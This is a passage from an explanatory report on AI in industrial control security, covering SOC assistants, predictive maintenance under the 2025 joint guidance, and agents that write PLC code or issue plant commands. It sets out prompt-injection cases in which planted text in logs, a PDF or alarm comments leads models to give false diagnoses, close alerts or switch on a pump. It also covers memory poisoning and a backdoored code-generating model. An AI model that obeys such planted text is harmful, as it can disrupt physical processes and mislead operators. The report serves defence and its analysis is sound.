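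The agents sometimes supported the false diagnosis with true details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the web server. This could make the advice more convincing to the person who has to approve it. Pasquini and colleagues blocked the attack by removing text written by users from the logs before the agent read them, and the agent performed ordinary repairs just as well. But in a SOC, the same defence would often remove evidence, such as an attacker's exact words.

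All these models have successors, and resistance is improving. GPT-4.1, for example, was harder to mislead than GPT-4o. But even the more careful of the two agent designs adopted the false repair in 82.2% of trials when running on GPT-4.1. The experiments also used office and cloud systems, where a mistaken command does not move physical equipment such as valves.

### A false verdict during a process upset

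Suppose a storm makes the river at the waterworks cloudy. The filters clog and the level in the treated-water tank starts to fall. An engineer uses the engineering workstation, the computer from which staff reprogram the PLCs, to change the limits for pumping and filter washing. These unusual commands trigger an alert.

A few hours earlier, an attacker had tried to log in to the waterworks' remote-access service with a username that contained a false note. It said that the engineering workstation was infected and that the standard response was to isolate it. The attacker did not need access to the plant and only had to guess that it had an engineering workstation. The assistant now retrieves both records and reports that an intruder is reprogramming the plant. How much harm follows depends on what the assistant is permitted to do.

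| Assistant's rights | What happens next | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | An analyst reads a false summary and has to decide what to do | Lost time, or a wrong decision if the analyst trusts the summary |
| Propose-only | The assistant also prepares the isolation for an analyst to approve | Little if the analyst calls the control room first; as bad as automatic action if the analyst simply approves |
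| Automatic action | The workstation loses its connection within seconds | The engineer cannot change the limits, and the tank keeps falling while staff look for the cause |

The PLCs would keep running their existing programs, which gives staff some time. But if the isolation interrupts a program transfer, it could leave a controller stopped. Reconnecting the workstation may also be slow, because analysts who believe the report will want to check the machine for malware first. The damage would be worse if the assistant isolated the SCADA server, because control-room operators would also be unable to monitor the tank.

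Human approval does not help if an intruder is using a workstation and planted text makes the assistant close the alert, because nobody receives a proposal to review. A read-only assistant cannot close the alert, but placing the alert at the bottom of a long list may have the same result. Operators should therefore require a separate permission for closing alerts.

Security products can stop machines even when nobody is attacking. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to its Falcon software, which runs deep inside Windows to catch malicious programs. Computers that received the update crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many computers by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike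 had sent the update to customers all at once. It later introduced staged releases and gave customers more control over when they receive updates.

### How fast a response has to be

The argument for automatic response is that people take too long. *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* (Medairy and Turner, 2026) reports research by Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor that sells such defences. A conventional SOC response took 45 minutes from the first alert to the incident commander's approval, while Booz Allen's automated attacker took six minutes to take over the domain, the system that manages an organisation's accounts and computers.

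This was a simulation by a company with a commercial interest, and an attacker who controls office accounts still has to get into the plant's systems. But real attackers also move quickly. Medairy and Turner cite figures from the security company ReliaQuest, in which attackers took 34 minutes to spread from the first machine to others, and four minutes in the fastest case.

Forescout, another security company, wants operators to decide in advance which responses they will delegate, within what limits, and how they will reverse them. It warns that requiring human approval for every action may fail if AI attackers learn to work on many industrial targets at once. Its vice-president for security intelligence, Rik Ferguson, told EM360Tech that defenders should stop assuming their opponents work at human speed.

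In *Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems*, Rodiles Delgado, Alanis Komiyama and colleagues argue that people must take part in decisions with direct physical consequences, because automated systems often lack knowledge of the wider situation. In their design for small nuclear reactors, an agent with read-only rights looks for weaknesses in a simulated copy of the plant. They acknowledge that human operators also have limits, including poor visibility and too much to attend to.

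The two positions differ less than they seem to. Medairy and Turner would let software quarantine a suspicious file by itself, require one person's confirmation before it revokes a login, and leave high-risk decisions to people following a prepared script. Forescout also keeps experts involved in safety-critical decisions, at least for now. They disagree mainly about medium-risk cases, where it is unclear whether an action on a computer will disturb the industrial process.

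Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) distinguish traditional automation, which carries out an action that people have already approved, from AI agents, which choose among several permitted actions. The need for speed supports traditional automation more than AI agents, because a fixed rule can isolate an infected office laptop within seconds without exposing a language model to the attacker's text. Slow approvals therefore do not show that a model should choose the action.

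"Reversible" has to apply to the process as well as the computer. Staff can reconnect a workstation, but they cannot undo an overflow or a loss of water pressure that occurred while it was offline. Automatic response is better suited to office accounts, outside network addresses and idle supplier connections. An operator could also close the link between IT and OT automatically, if tests have shown that the plant runs safely without it. Attackers may try to trigger any of these responses, so the tests should cover a bad moment, such as a storm when staff need the supplier's help.

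For the engineering workstation, the quickest safe check may be a call to the control room. The operator on duty knows about the storm and can say in a minute or two whether the commands are legitimate. An agreement letting the SOC act on that operator's word, without waiting for an incident commander, could remove much of the 45-minute delay.

### Limiting what an assistant can do

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that can only choose from a short list of actions, such as blocking an address or disabling a user, and name a target. It cannot write commands. Separate software checks the target's format and builds the command from a template. In a live test with 54 alerts, the assistant proposed 41 actions. One named an invalid target, which the format check would have rejected. Four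 would have blocked an address when the right response was to disable a misused account. None took effect, because each needed a person's approval.

A filter in front of the model raised detection of hostile text from 50 of 200 samples to 189, and wrongly stopped only one of 1,000 harmless log entries. It also raised the typical processing time from 0.3 seconds to 14 seconds. Most of the hostile samples came from general collections of harmful requests, so the filter may do worse against believable repair advice of the kind Pasquini and colleagues used. The format check also has a gap, because it accepts the address of a SCADA server as a valid target.

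Operators can close that gap with a list of assets that the assistant may never isolate. Process engineers should help write the list, which should include engineering workstations, SCADA servers and anything connected to a safety instrumented system. The software that carries out isolations has to enforce it, because planted text could cause a model to ignore a list in its instructions. Intruders will find these machines attractive, so each one needs closer monitoring and an agreed alternative to isolation, such as blocking its internet traffic while leaving its connection to the PLCs open.

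The assistant should have its own account, so that staff can see what it did and disable it without locking out an analyst. That account should be able to read security logs but not log in to plant equipment. If the assistant also proposes actions, approved ones should run under a second account that the model cannot use directly. Blocking the assistant's access to outside web addresses would remove the route that EchoLeak used to send data out.

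Operators also need a record of exactly what the assistant read, including retrieved log entries, along with the model version, its answer, any action taken and the name of the person who approved it. Recording only the question and the final summary is not enough, because the text that changed the verdict may be in an entry the summary omits. Staff should review a random sample of closed alerts every week. Tsegai and colleagues also suggest having a second agent challenge each proposed decision and a third judge the evidence, with a higher standard for dismissing an alert than for escalating it.

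Supplier updates, whether to the model or to the software on each machine, should go first to test machines, then to a few office computers, and finally, if those run without trouble, to computers that support the plant. If the supplier hosts the model, the contract should require advance notice of changes or access to a fixed version. After each change, staff should repeat a set of tests with planted text. The set should include fake notes from administrators and plausible repair advice, because a model that rejects "ignore previous instructions" may still accept both.

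## A predictive maintenance model under the 2025 joint government guidance

Predictive maintenance means repairing a machine when its data suggest that it will soon fail, instead of at fixed intervals or after a breakdown. The forecasting models use mostly numerical data from the plant, so outsiders can influence them in fewer ways than they can influence a language model that processes security logs. But a wrong forecast can leave a failing machine in service.

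On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries released the *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance on using AI in industrial plants. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and the cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP contributed, as did Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks, which sell some of the kinds of security products the agencies recommend.

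The guidance is voluntary and has four principles. Operators should understand AI and its risks, consider whether it suits the particular OT use, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and failsafe mechanisms. The agencies also want operators to check whether an established technology would meet the need before turning to AI. For some machines, an alarm that sounds when vibration passes a fixed limit may be enough. In its press release, NSA (2025) advises operators to adopt AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

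### The generator example

The agencies use the example of a fictional operator that loses time and money to generator failures. The operator considers a model that would use past sensor readings and maintenance records to detect likely failures 30 days in advance. The system must protect the data in storage and in transit, and log every access or change. False alarms must be rare, and each alarm must give staff enough context to act on. Data collection must stay within 80% of network bandwidth.

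The bandwidth cap protects the control system, because the model's data may share cables with readings and commands. The wording is unclear about whether the 80% covers all traffic or only the model's data. On a 100-megabit-per-second link, a cap on all traffic would always leave 20 megabits per second free. A cap on the model's data alone would let that data use 80 and leave 20 for everything else, including a flood of alarms in an emergency. An operator should therefore cap total traffic and test the cap at the plant's busiest moments.

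The fictional project succeeds if it cuts downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and raises overall equipment effectiveness by 10%. Factories usually calculate that last measure as

effectiveness = availability × performance × quality

where availability is the share of planned time that the machine runs, performance compares its output with what it should produce in that time, and quality is the share of the output that is good. Suppose the generator is down 10% of the time. A 25% cut reduces that to 7.5%, so availability rises from 0.90 to 0.925 and effectiveness by less than 3%. For the cut in downtime to deliver the full 10% by itself, the generator would have to start out broken almost 29% of the time. An operator who wants to borrow these targets should first check them against its own machines.

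### From the sensor to the work order

In a typical arrangement, a vibration sensor on one of the generator's bearings sends readings to the historian. A one-way link copies them to a server outside the plant network, where the model estimates the chance of failure within 30 days. If the chance is high enough, the software proposes a work order to send a technician to the machine. The table shows what could go wrong at each step and which of the agencies' controls applies.

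| Step | Possible fault | Possible attack | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A loose mounting hides the vibration | False readings make a worn bearing look healthy | Comparison with other sensors or a technician's own senses |
| Historian | Gaps in the data, or a past breakdown with the wrong date | Someone erases the warning signs that preceded past failures | Access limits, encryption, a log of every change |
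| One-way transfer | Late or incomplete data; an overloaded network | Someone alters files awaiting collection | Audited storage between the networks, bandwidth cap |
| Model | Drift as the generator ages or its load changes | Someone replaces the model or raises its alarm limit | Logged inputs and outputs, limits on safe behaviour, a backup of a known good state |
| Work order | The order names the wrong generator | Someone forges an order or cancels a real one | A separate identity for the AI, review under the plant's usual procedure for changes |

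Errors at the sensor are the hardest to correct later, because encryption and access logs preserve false readings along with true ones. The agencies suggest training staff to check AI results against temperature, voltage or what they see and hear. A failing bearing often heats up as well as vibrates, so a technician with a thermometer may be able to check a forecast in minutes.

### Why the plant should push its data out

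A model outside the plant network could log in to the historian and fetch the readings it needs. That requires an opening in the firewall, an account on the historian and a password stored on the model's server, and all three stay in place at all times. An intruder who takes over the server can use them to enter the plant network.

The agencies prefer a push-based design, in which the plant sends data out and the firewall can block every connection that starts outside. Where data must cross to the business network, they recommend one-way transfer and staging buffers, which are intermediate stores that staff can audit. The model then reads from the buffer and never connects to the historian.

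Pushing data from the plant is safer than letting the receiver fetch it, but an ordinary network connection carries replies even when the plant opened it. A compromised receiver might use those replies to attack the program that sends the data. A data diode blocks the replies, but the receiver then cannot request missing data, so the sender should number its files and perhaps send each one twice.

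The fictional operator wants to process its data in near-real time, which seems unnecessary because a forecast 30 days ahead loses little if the readings arrive an hour late. Hourly batches would be easier to audit, and the plant could delay them when the network is busy.

One-way transfer does not keep the exported data secret. The agencies are most concerned about engineering records such as network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety information, which remain useful to attackers for years. Process readings lose their value sooner, but a model trained on them may retain traces of them for much longer. The generator model needs readings and repair records but not network diagrams, so the operator should not export the diagrams.

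The model's results also have to get back to the plant. The agencies would prefer that its performance appear on the screens control-room operators already use, but a one-way link out of the plant cannot carry anything to those screens. A separate display in the control room, connected only to the model's side, would avoid opening a path inward. Work orders also carry the model's results back, so if an intruder on the model's server can make it recommend the wrong repair, a technician may carry out that repair without any hostile traffic entering the plant.

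### Noticing when the model goes wrong

Monitoring starts with an inventory of the AI components and everything that relies on them. For the generator, that would include the model, its server and the transfer program. It should also include less obvious items, such as a spreadsheet that planners use to order spare parts based on the forecasts, so that staff know what else is affected if the model fails.

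The agencies ask operators to log the model's inputs and outputs with timestamps. They also ask operators to give the AI its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and ordinary machines, for the same reason that a SOC assistant needs its own account.

The agencies suggest catching errors with statistical process control, which flags values far outside their usual range. Suppose the model usually predicts 10 hours of downtime a month, with a standard deviation of 2 hours. A common rule flags anything more than three standard deviations from the average, which here means below 4 hours or above 16. That would catch a sudden jump after a faulty update but miss a frozen sensor that reports the same healthy vibration every day, because the forecast would stay close to 10. Staff therefore also need checks on the inputs, such as an alarm for a reading that has stopped changing.

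Drift in this kind of model takes time to detect. Denrich Sananda, an industrial security consultant, recommends in Smart Industry's *Where AI belongs in OT* (2026) that manufacturers compare predictions with real outcomes and set thresholds for retraining. But nobody can fully judge a 30-day forecast until 30 days have passed, and if staff replace the part in the meantime, they never find out whether it would have failed. A model that flags sound bearings can therefore appear perfect, because staff replace every bearing it flags and no generator breaks down. The operator can recover much of the missing evidence by having a workshop inspect the removed parts and record their wear.

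The agencies also want operators to validate models in simulation and then keep refining them with new plant data. As with a detector, an engineer should approve each new version to guard against gradual poisoning.

### Returning to conventional maintenance

Operators should decide in advance how badly an AI system has to perform before the plant stops relying on it. The agencies call for failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. For the generator, that could mean going back to fixed service intervals and simple vibration alarms if the model misses a serious failure or receives no data for three days.

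This fallback is easier than most because the generator keeps running whatever happens to the model. AI that adjusts a process directly is harder to replace, and the agencies warn that its errors can escalate before anyone notices. They advise operators to limit direct control by AI unless a person takes part in the decisions.

Even an easy fallback such as a fixed service schedule needs upkeep. The schedule has to match the machines as they are now, and the storeroom has to stock parts for repairs that no model predicted a month ahead. Staff must also revisit decisions they made while the model was wrong. If they postponed a bearing inspection because of its predictions, the bearing remains a danger after they switch the model off.

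The agencies tell operators to write the new kinds of failure into their safety procedures and incident plans, including how to bypass or replace the AI. *SoK* (2026), a paper on advanced AI in critical infrastructure, also calls for degraded-mode exercises, in which staff practise working with part of the system out of action. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, reports that only 29% of organisations in the 2026 SANS survey test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. Seven security vendors sponsored the survey, and some of them benefit when operators feel unprepared.

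### The failure nobody predicts

The only entry under "Risk" in the generator example is that a badly performing model could lead staff to replace equipment too early. A model can also miss a failure, which is usually worse, because an unexpected breakdown can wreck the generator or injure someone, while a needless replacement wastes a part and some labour. An attacker who wants to do damage also has more to gain from suppressing a true warning than from causing a false one.

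Elsewhere, the agencies tell operators to know how many false negatives to expect and warn that people who rely too heavily on AI may overlook safety information that the AI has missed. But a planner who uses the example as a template will get a risk assessment that leaves out missed failures, which are the more dangerous error.

The example's targets would not reveal the omission. Suppose a site's generators fail eight times a year, and each failure stops a machine for 20 hours, or 160 hours in total. A planned repair takes only 5 hours. A model that catches three of the eight failures saves 45 hours. That cuts downtime by 28%, which beats the target even though the model missed five failures. If one of those five starts a fire, the annual figures may still look good. An operator should add a target for the share of failures caught, with a stricter one for failures that could hurt people.

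Sananda writes that an AI system that recommends maintenance schedules "adds very little operational risk". This is mostly true if the model can only add inspections to the normal schedule, because an error then usually results in wasted work. The risk grows when staff postpone or skip a service because of a favorable forecast. But some of the 15% saving in maintenance costs would probably have to come from skipped services.

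A cautious operator could let the model bring maintenance forward but require an engineer to approve every delay, although this would give up part of the saving. Technicians should also inspect a few randomly chosen generators that the model rates as healthy, since nobody would otherwise have a reason to look at them.

### Language models and safety decisions

The agencies are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they can invent plausible but false answers. This warning is not aimed at the generator's model, which predicts failures from numbers. However, a language model could be added later, for instance to summarise technicians' notes or draft work orders.

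Safety decisions are not always obvious. If the generator supplies emergency power to cooling pumps, postponing its repair affects safety, even though the change looks routine on a planner's calendar. A language model that only summarizes technicians' notes could also cause the delay by leaving out a remark about overheating. The planner should therefore see the original note beside the summary.

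In *Ensuring AI is Working For You ... Securely*, a collection of industry reactions, Marcus Fowler, who runs Darktrace's US government business, welcomed the guidance's caution about language models. Darktrace contributed to the guidance and has a commercial interest in it, because it sells the behaviour-based anomaly detection that he praises the agencies for recommending. The log experiments described earlier independently support the caution, showing how easily planted text can change a language model's conclusions.

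### Reviewers who may lose their skills

Most of the safeguards depend on staff, who have to review the forecasts, notice when they make no sense and take over when the model fails. The same guidance warns that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need for this.

The agencies argue that taking part in decisions keeps people trained, but that depends on what they do. Someone who approves work orders all day gets little practice in diagnosing a generator. Sananda adds that people who receive too many alerts may start approving them automatically. *SoK* argues that human control needs exercise and upkeep, and that having the formal authority to override a system doesn't prove that people control it.

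Zorz reports that 68% of the SANS respondents said losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk. In the smaller survey of security leaders, only 58% of the cyberattack exercises required plant managers and frontline staff to attend, even though they would have to run the process by hand.

Operators could counter the loss of skill by having technicians examine a few generators each month and write down their own diagnosis before they see the model's forecast. This would keep the technicians in practice and give the operator an independent check on the model. Where the diagnosis and the forecast differ, either the model has drifted or the technicians need training, and a closer inspection should show which.

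### Missing standards and weak explanations

The agencies concede that international technical standards for AI mainly suit office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that industrial plants require. They list three documents from the European standards body ETSI, all on AI security in general. An operator buying a maintenance model for a generator therefore has to rely heavily on its own tests. The agencies recommend testing the model in simplified tests first, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then in the live plant.

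The guidance encourages staff to ask for clear explanations of why a model gave a particular answer, but later calls it an open question whether the available explanation techniques are good enough for OT. For maintenance, an explanation is most useful when it points to something a person can check. If the software attributes a warning to rising vibration in the rear bearing, a technician can measure that bearing, whereas a risk score alone doesn't show where to start. The check is worth making even if the tool has misdescribed how the model reached its answer.

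### Criticism and adoption

Agnidipta Sarkar of the security company ColorTokens, another contributor to *Ensuring AI is Working For You ... Securely*, called the guidance a "brilliant effort" but criticised it for offering little on how to contain an AI system that attackers have already compromised. He also objected that it assumes operators will detect the compromise. He said intruders stay in OT networks for 237 days on average, so poisoned data could go unnoticed for months. He gave no source for the figure. The SANS respondents reported catching many incidents within a day, although a survey can count only detected intrusions.

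His point about containment is weaker for the generator than for AI with a live connection to controllers, because one-way transfer keeps an intruder on the model's server from reaching the plant over that link. His point about detection is stronger. Performance thresholds cannot trigger a fallback until someone measures poor performance, and a maintenance model may take months to show it. Random inspections help because technicians carry them out whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

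Older plants may be unable to follow some of the advice. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security ...*, quotes John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, on a different report from an industry coalition. Strand considers such recommendations good advice that arrived 15 or 20 years late. He says some old systems cannot be replaced easily, or even isolated from the rest of the network, without serious operational problems.

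The joint guidance acknowledges part of this difficulty, noting that old equipment often lacks standard data formats and computing power. For a generator, the operator may be able to avoid the problem by fitting a separate vibration sensor to the casing and sending its readings over a separate network, without changing the old controller. The model would then lack the controller's data, such as load and speed, and would probably make worse forecasts.

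Evidence on adoption is indirect. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) summarises a Takepoint Research survey on AI for industrial cybersecurity rather than maintenance. Nozomi co-sponsored the survey and sells AI-based monitoring. Of the respondents, 87.7% were using, testing, evaluating or planning to use such AI, but only 7.9% had deployed it for several functions.

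Safeguards lagged behind the interest. Just over a third of respondents had controls to protect their AI from manipulation, and 7.6% were very confident in those controls because they had tested them. Only 11.9% had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or operational continuity. Operators without such a map will struggle to decide which forecasts need an engineer's approval and which failures to rehearse.

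## AI agents that write control code or issue commands

AI agents can write the programs that PLCs run or send commands to running equipment, such as a new set point for a tank. A maintenance forecast, by contrast, changes nothing until somebody acts on it. Suppliers already sell agents that write control code. Agents that command equipment appear mainly in demonstrations and research, though free software makes them easy to try.

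### Products in use and research prototypes

Siemens builds AI into TIA Portal, the software engineers use to program its PLCs. Automation World's *Siemens Demonstrates Generative AI Copilot to Automate Engineering Tasks* describes a 2025 beta of the Engineering Copilot TIA, which changed parts of a project by itself after an engineer described the task in ordinary language. Siemens' *Engineering Copilot TIA Standard* lists PLC code, test cases, operator screens and drive configurations among what the copilot can generate.

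The Eigen Engineering Agent, a newer product that grew out of the Siemens Industrial Copilot family, plans a task, writes the code, checks its own work and revises it before an engineer reviews the result. It has been on general sale since 20 April 2026, according to Motion and Mechatronics' *Siemens Takes AI for the Physical World to the Next Level* (2026). Gangdolf's *Siemens automation in mid-2026* (2026) reports that the industrial group thyssenkrupp has been introducing the Copilot family worldwide since 2025.

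Siemens piloted the agent with more than 100 companies in 19 countries and says it works two to five times faster than manual methods. The launch announcement does not include an error rate or the number of customers that have loaded AI-written code into running machinery.

Agents that issue commands need a connection to the plant's software. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes research agents that use MCP to call machine functions through OPC UA, a communication standard for industrial equipment. Anyone can also download open-source software that connects an AI assistant to a Siemens WinCC SCADA system and lets it read and write values. Someone could therefore give an agent control rights in a plant without a purchase or a security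 review.

### What an attacker gains when a model can act

veganmosfet (2025), in *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, tested that WinCC software on a mock-up. In the scenario, an engineer who also used Claude for office work asked it to summarise a PDF attached to an email. The PDF looked like a salary request but contained hidden instructions. Claude wrote the summary and also sent a command to switch on the main pump. The engineer had earlier clicked "always accept" for such commands, so nothing asked for confirmation.

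That was one demonstration with a 2025 model. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) measured success rates for five models by planting instructions in material for six industrial tasks, including writing maintenance work orders. The instructions worked in 65.1% of 3,000 trials. They worked less often when hidden in a source document (57.0%) than when added to the end of the prompt (73.2%). Success rates differed more between models. They were 89.7% for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for a Claude Sonnet model.

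Instructions to change a fact were the most effective, working in every GPT-4o trial, 45% of the Claude trials, and 97% of the maintenance trials across all models. Watson and colleagues suggest that such instructions succeed because they resemble ordinary corrections. The tests used invented documents, and a program judged success by searching the output for telltale text. Even so, a model may be more likely to accept a claim that a tank's maximum level has risen to 95% than to follow an order to ignore its rules. Watson and colleagues recommend checking facts against more than one source.

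Such a sentence could appear in many places in a plant. An agent may read equipment manuals, alarm comments, notes in old PLC code, and tag names (the labels engineers give to readings and commands). Contractors and suppliers write much of this material. In June 2026 Siemens extended the Eigen agent to read electrical design files and create tags from them. Engineers no longer have to retype device lists, but a file from an outside design firm can now influence the control program.

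General-purpose agents separate trusted from untrusted text poorly. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four such agents, and all four put trusted and untrusted text into a single context, the text the model works from. All four also enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes over that code may be able to bypass the permissions. Commercial engineering assistants may be better isolated, but buyers should ask vendors how the isolation works.

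Brief manipulation of an agent can have lasting effects if the agent stores false information in its memory. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies and describes how a false observation can enter an agent's memory, alter later plans and trigger a command. Suppose an alarm comment at the waterworks claims that the tank's level sensor reads ten points too high, and the agent saves this claim. Weeks later, after staff have deleted the comment, the agent still subtracts ten points from a correct reading. In the 22 experimental studies they analysed most closely, Baek and colleagues found less testing of attacks that persist or unfold over a long period.

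The agent's credentials determine what someone who manipulates it can do. In *How Can You Trust Agentic AI?*, Lebert, Nguyen and Sanghvi (2026) of Booz Allen warn that someone with few rights may get a highly privileged agent to act on their behalf. At the waterworks, a contractor who may only view tank levels could ask an agent to change one. Lebert and colleagues suggest a "composite identity" that combines the agent's identity with that of the person making the request, so that neither gains extra rights from the other.

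A permission can also go out of date. For example, at six in the morning an engineer might approve draining one tank for cleaning because a second tank can supply the town. The cleaning crew arrives late, so the agent doesn't open the drain valve until noon. By then the second tank's pump has failed, but nobody checked that tank again before the valve opened. The "always accept" click in the WinCC demonstration was a more extreme case, because that approval had no expiry.

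### A language model with a learned checker

Simulating each command before it reaches the plant might catch unsafe ones. In *Neuro-Agentic Control*, Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this and tested it on recordings from the SWaT water treatment testbed. It used two Google models: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model, planned the commands, and TimesFM, which forecasts series of numbers, checked them.

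The data came from a July 2019 recording with 14,996 rows, covering about three hours of normal operation and one hour of attacks. The researchers used only the readings from the stage 3 tank's level gauge during the attack period. TimesFM read the last 720 values and forecast the next 24. If the forecast rose above 1,000 millimetres, the system gave the planner the recent trend and extracts from an operating manual. The planner had to return three plans for draining the tank, each with a rate and a duration.

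A fixed check first rejected any plan that would add water, drain more than 60 millimetres per time step, or last fewer than 5 or more than 50 steps. For each remaining plan, the system adjusted the forecast as

adjusted level at step t = forecast level at step t + μ × min(t + 1, δ)

where μ is the drain rate (a negative number), δ is the duration, and t starts at 0. It chose the plan with the lowest peak, or simply kept monitoring if no plan lowered the peak. For example, if the forecast is a steady 1,040 millimetres and the plan drains 50 per step, the adjusted level is 990 at the first step and 940 at the second. The peak falls to 990, and the system counts a breach as prevented.

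The researchers ran 15 trials, adding a sudden spike, a gradual drift or a noisy rise to the sensor readings. For comparison, they replaced TimesFM with two neural networks trained on the SWaT data, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) and a temporal convolutional network (TCN).

| Forecasting model | Trials with a forecast above 1,000 mm | Breaches prevented | Mean peak after any action, all 15 trials |
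|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 8 | 5 | 975 mm |
| LSTM | 4 | 4 | 960 mm |
| TCN | 6 | 2 | 976 mm |

Gopali and colleagues conclude that TimesFM performed best because it prevented 5 breaches in 15 trials, compared with 4 and 2 for the other two models. But they judged each model on its own forecast, so a model that predicts higher levels gets more chances to prevent a breach. The LSTM prevented every breach it forecast. The study didn't use a plant or plant simulator to check whether the tank would have overflowed, and a difference of one trial in 15 could easily be due to chance.

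The drain rates also look unrealistic. The recording has about one row per second. If the experiment kept that spacing, draining 50 millimetres per step would lower the water by half a metre in ten seconds. At SWaT's normal flow of 19 litres a minute, only a tank about nine centimetres in diameter would drain that fast.

The safety claim is also weaker than it appears. The system executed no invalid action. Gopali and colleagues credit TimesFM with catching proposals that would have added water, but the fixed check already rejects those. Every plan that passes the check has a negative drain rate, so the formula always lowers the forecast. The simulation can therefore rank these plans but never flag one as dangerous. It also does not penalize draining too much, although an empty tank could damage the pumps.

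### When the planner and checker share a sensor

The planner and the checker relied on the same level gauge, so a false reading could mislead both. Gopali and colleagues describe their drift attack as sensor bias and their noise attack as sensor corruption. Under either attack, the true level might be normal, in which case draining the tank would be a mistake. Two of the five successes came from trials with these attacks.

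In the 2015 SWaT attack that falsely raised this tank's reported level, the PLC was already pumping out too much water. Given the same reading, the planner would probably have proposed an emergency drain and the checker would have approved it, making the damage worse. If an attacker instead held the reported level at 700 while the tank filled, the forecast would probably stay below 1,000, so the planner would never receive a request.

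Gopali and colleagues acknowledge that their adjustment leaves out inflow, pressure surges and sensor delay, and they propose replacing it with a calibrated simulator. A simulator that also used flow-meter readings could detect when the level didn't match the water entering and leaving, but it would still fail if the attacker controlled those meters too. Lebert and colleagues point to "dissimilar redundancy" in aircraft, where parallel systems differ so that one event cannot disable them all. For the tank, that means a checker with its own level gauge and cable, backed by a float switch that uses no software.

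Speed was a smaller problem. A full decision took 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, which is acceptable for a slowly filling tank but too slow for many fast machines. Adding tanks, pumps and valves would increase the number of combinations to simulate.

### Errors in AI-written PLC code

A PLC runs its program in repeated scans, each time reading the inputs, executing the program and updating the outputs. Code that compiles, meaning the software accepts it as valid, can still open a valve one scan too early. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, tested eight language models on 301 programming tasks. They ran each program beside a correct reference and compared the outputs after every scan.

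Across the models and four ways of using them, 84% of attempts compiled but only 72% behaved correctly. When the best model, GPT-5.5, wrote the code directly, 97% of its attempts compiled and 84% behaved correctly. Newer models may do better, but the effect of program length suggests that real plants are harder than the benchmark. The table gives the combined results for writing code directly.

| Lines in the reference program | Compiled | Behaved correctly |
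|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 91% | 87% |
| 21–40 | 89% | 80% |
| 41–80 | 73% | 55% |
| More than 80 | 73% | 49% |

Half of the reference programs had 29 lines or fewer, which is far shorter than most plant programs. Researchers examined 157 programs written by five of the models that ran to the end but gave wrong outputs. The most common faults were incorrect output updates (43 programs), faulty arithmetic or limits (35), and errors in timing or the order of operations (25).

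Some errors in AI-written control code affect the outputs only briefly, so a test can miss them. In one task, GPT-4o had to write code that moves values along a row of four memory positions, which might be used to track faulty items on a conveyor. The code updated the positions in the wrong order, so one value overwrote all four. A reset two scans later made the outputs correct again. Checking only the last scan would have missed 98 of the 157 faulty programs, and checking every fifth scan would have missed 34.

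Chen and colleagues improved the results by having a model write tests first and then five versions of the program. Their software sent compilation errors back to the model to fix and chose the version that did best on the tests. Correct programs rose from 75% to 83%, so about one in six still failed. The same model wrote the tests and the code, so it could misread the requirement in both. An engineering agent that validates its own work may have the same weakness, so an engineer should write at least some of the tests.

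Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program satisfies stated rules, is a more independent check. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) cites LLM4PLC, an earlier system that combined formal verification with grammar and compiler checks and raised successful PLC code generation from 47% to 72%. But the proof covers only the rules someone wrote down. If nobody specified that a pump must stop when its sensor fails, a verified program may keep it running.

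AI can also write code for the wrong equipment. *Real Package, Wrong Controller* (Rashid, Hira and Rath, 2026) examined 883 scripts that language models had written to attack controllers. Between 14% and 20% of them, depending on how strictly mismatches were counted, used a real software library made for another manufacturer's devices. In a smaller balanced sample, 96.6% of the mismatched scripts called only packages and functions that exist, so a search for invented names would not have flagged them. A mismatch doesn't prove that a script would fail, and code written to run a plant may have a different error rate. Operators should still check AI-written code against the exact controller that will run it.

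An attacker could also plant flaws by tampering with the model that writes the code. *RTL-Breaker* (2024) demonstrated this for chip design, where a compromised model produced an inefficient circuit whenever a request contained the word "arithmetic". The circuit still added numbers correctly, so it would have passed tests of its results. PLC code differs from chip design, but a flaw with a rare trigger could also pass plant tests if nobody tested the trigger.

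### What a fixed limit can stop

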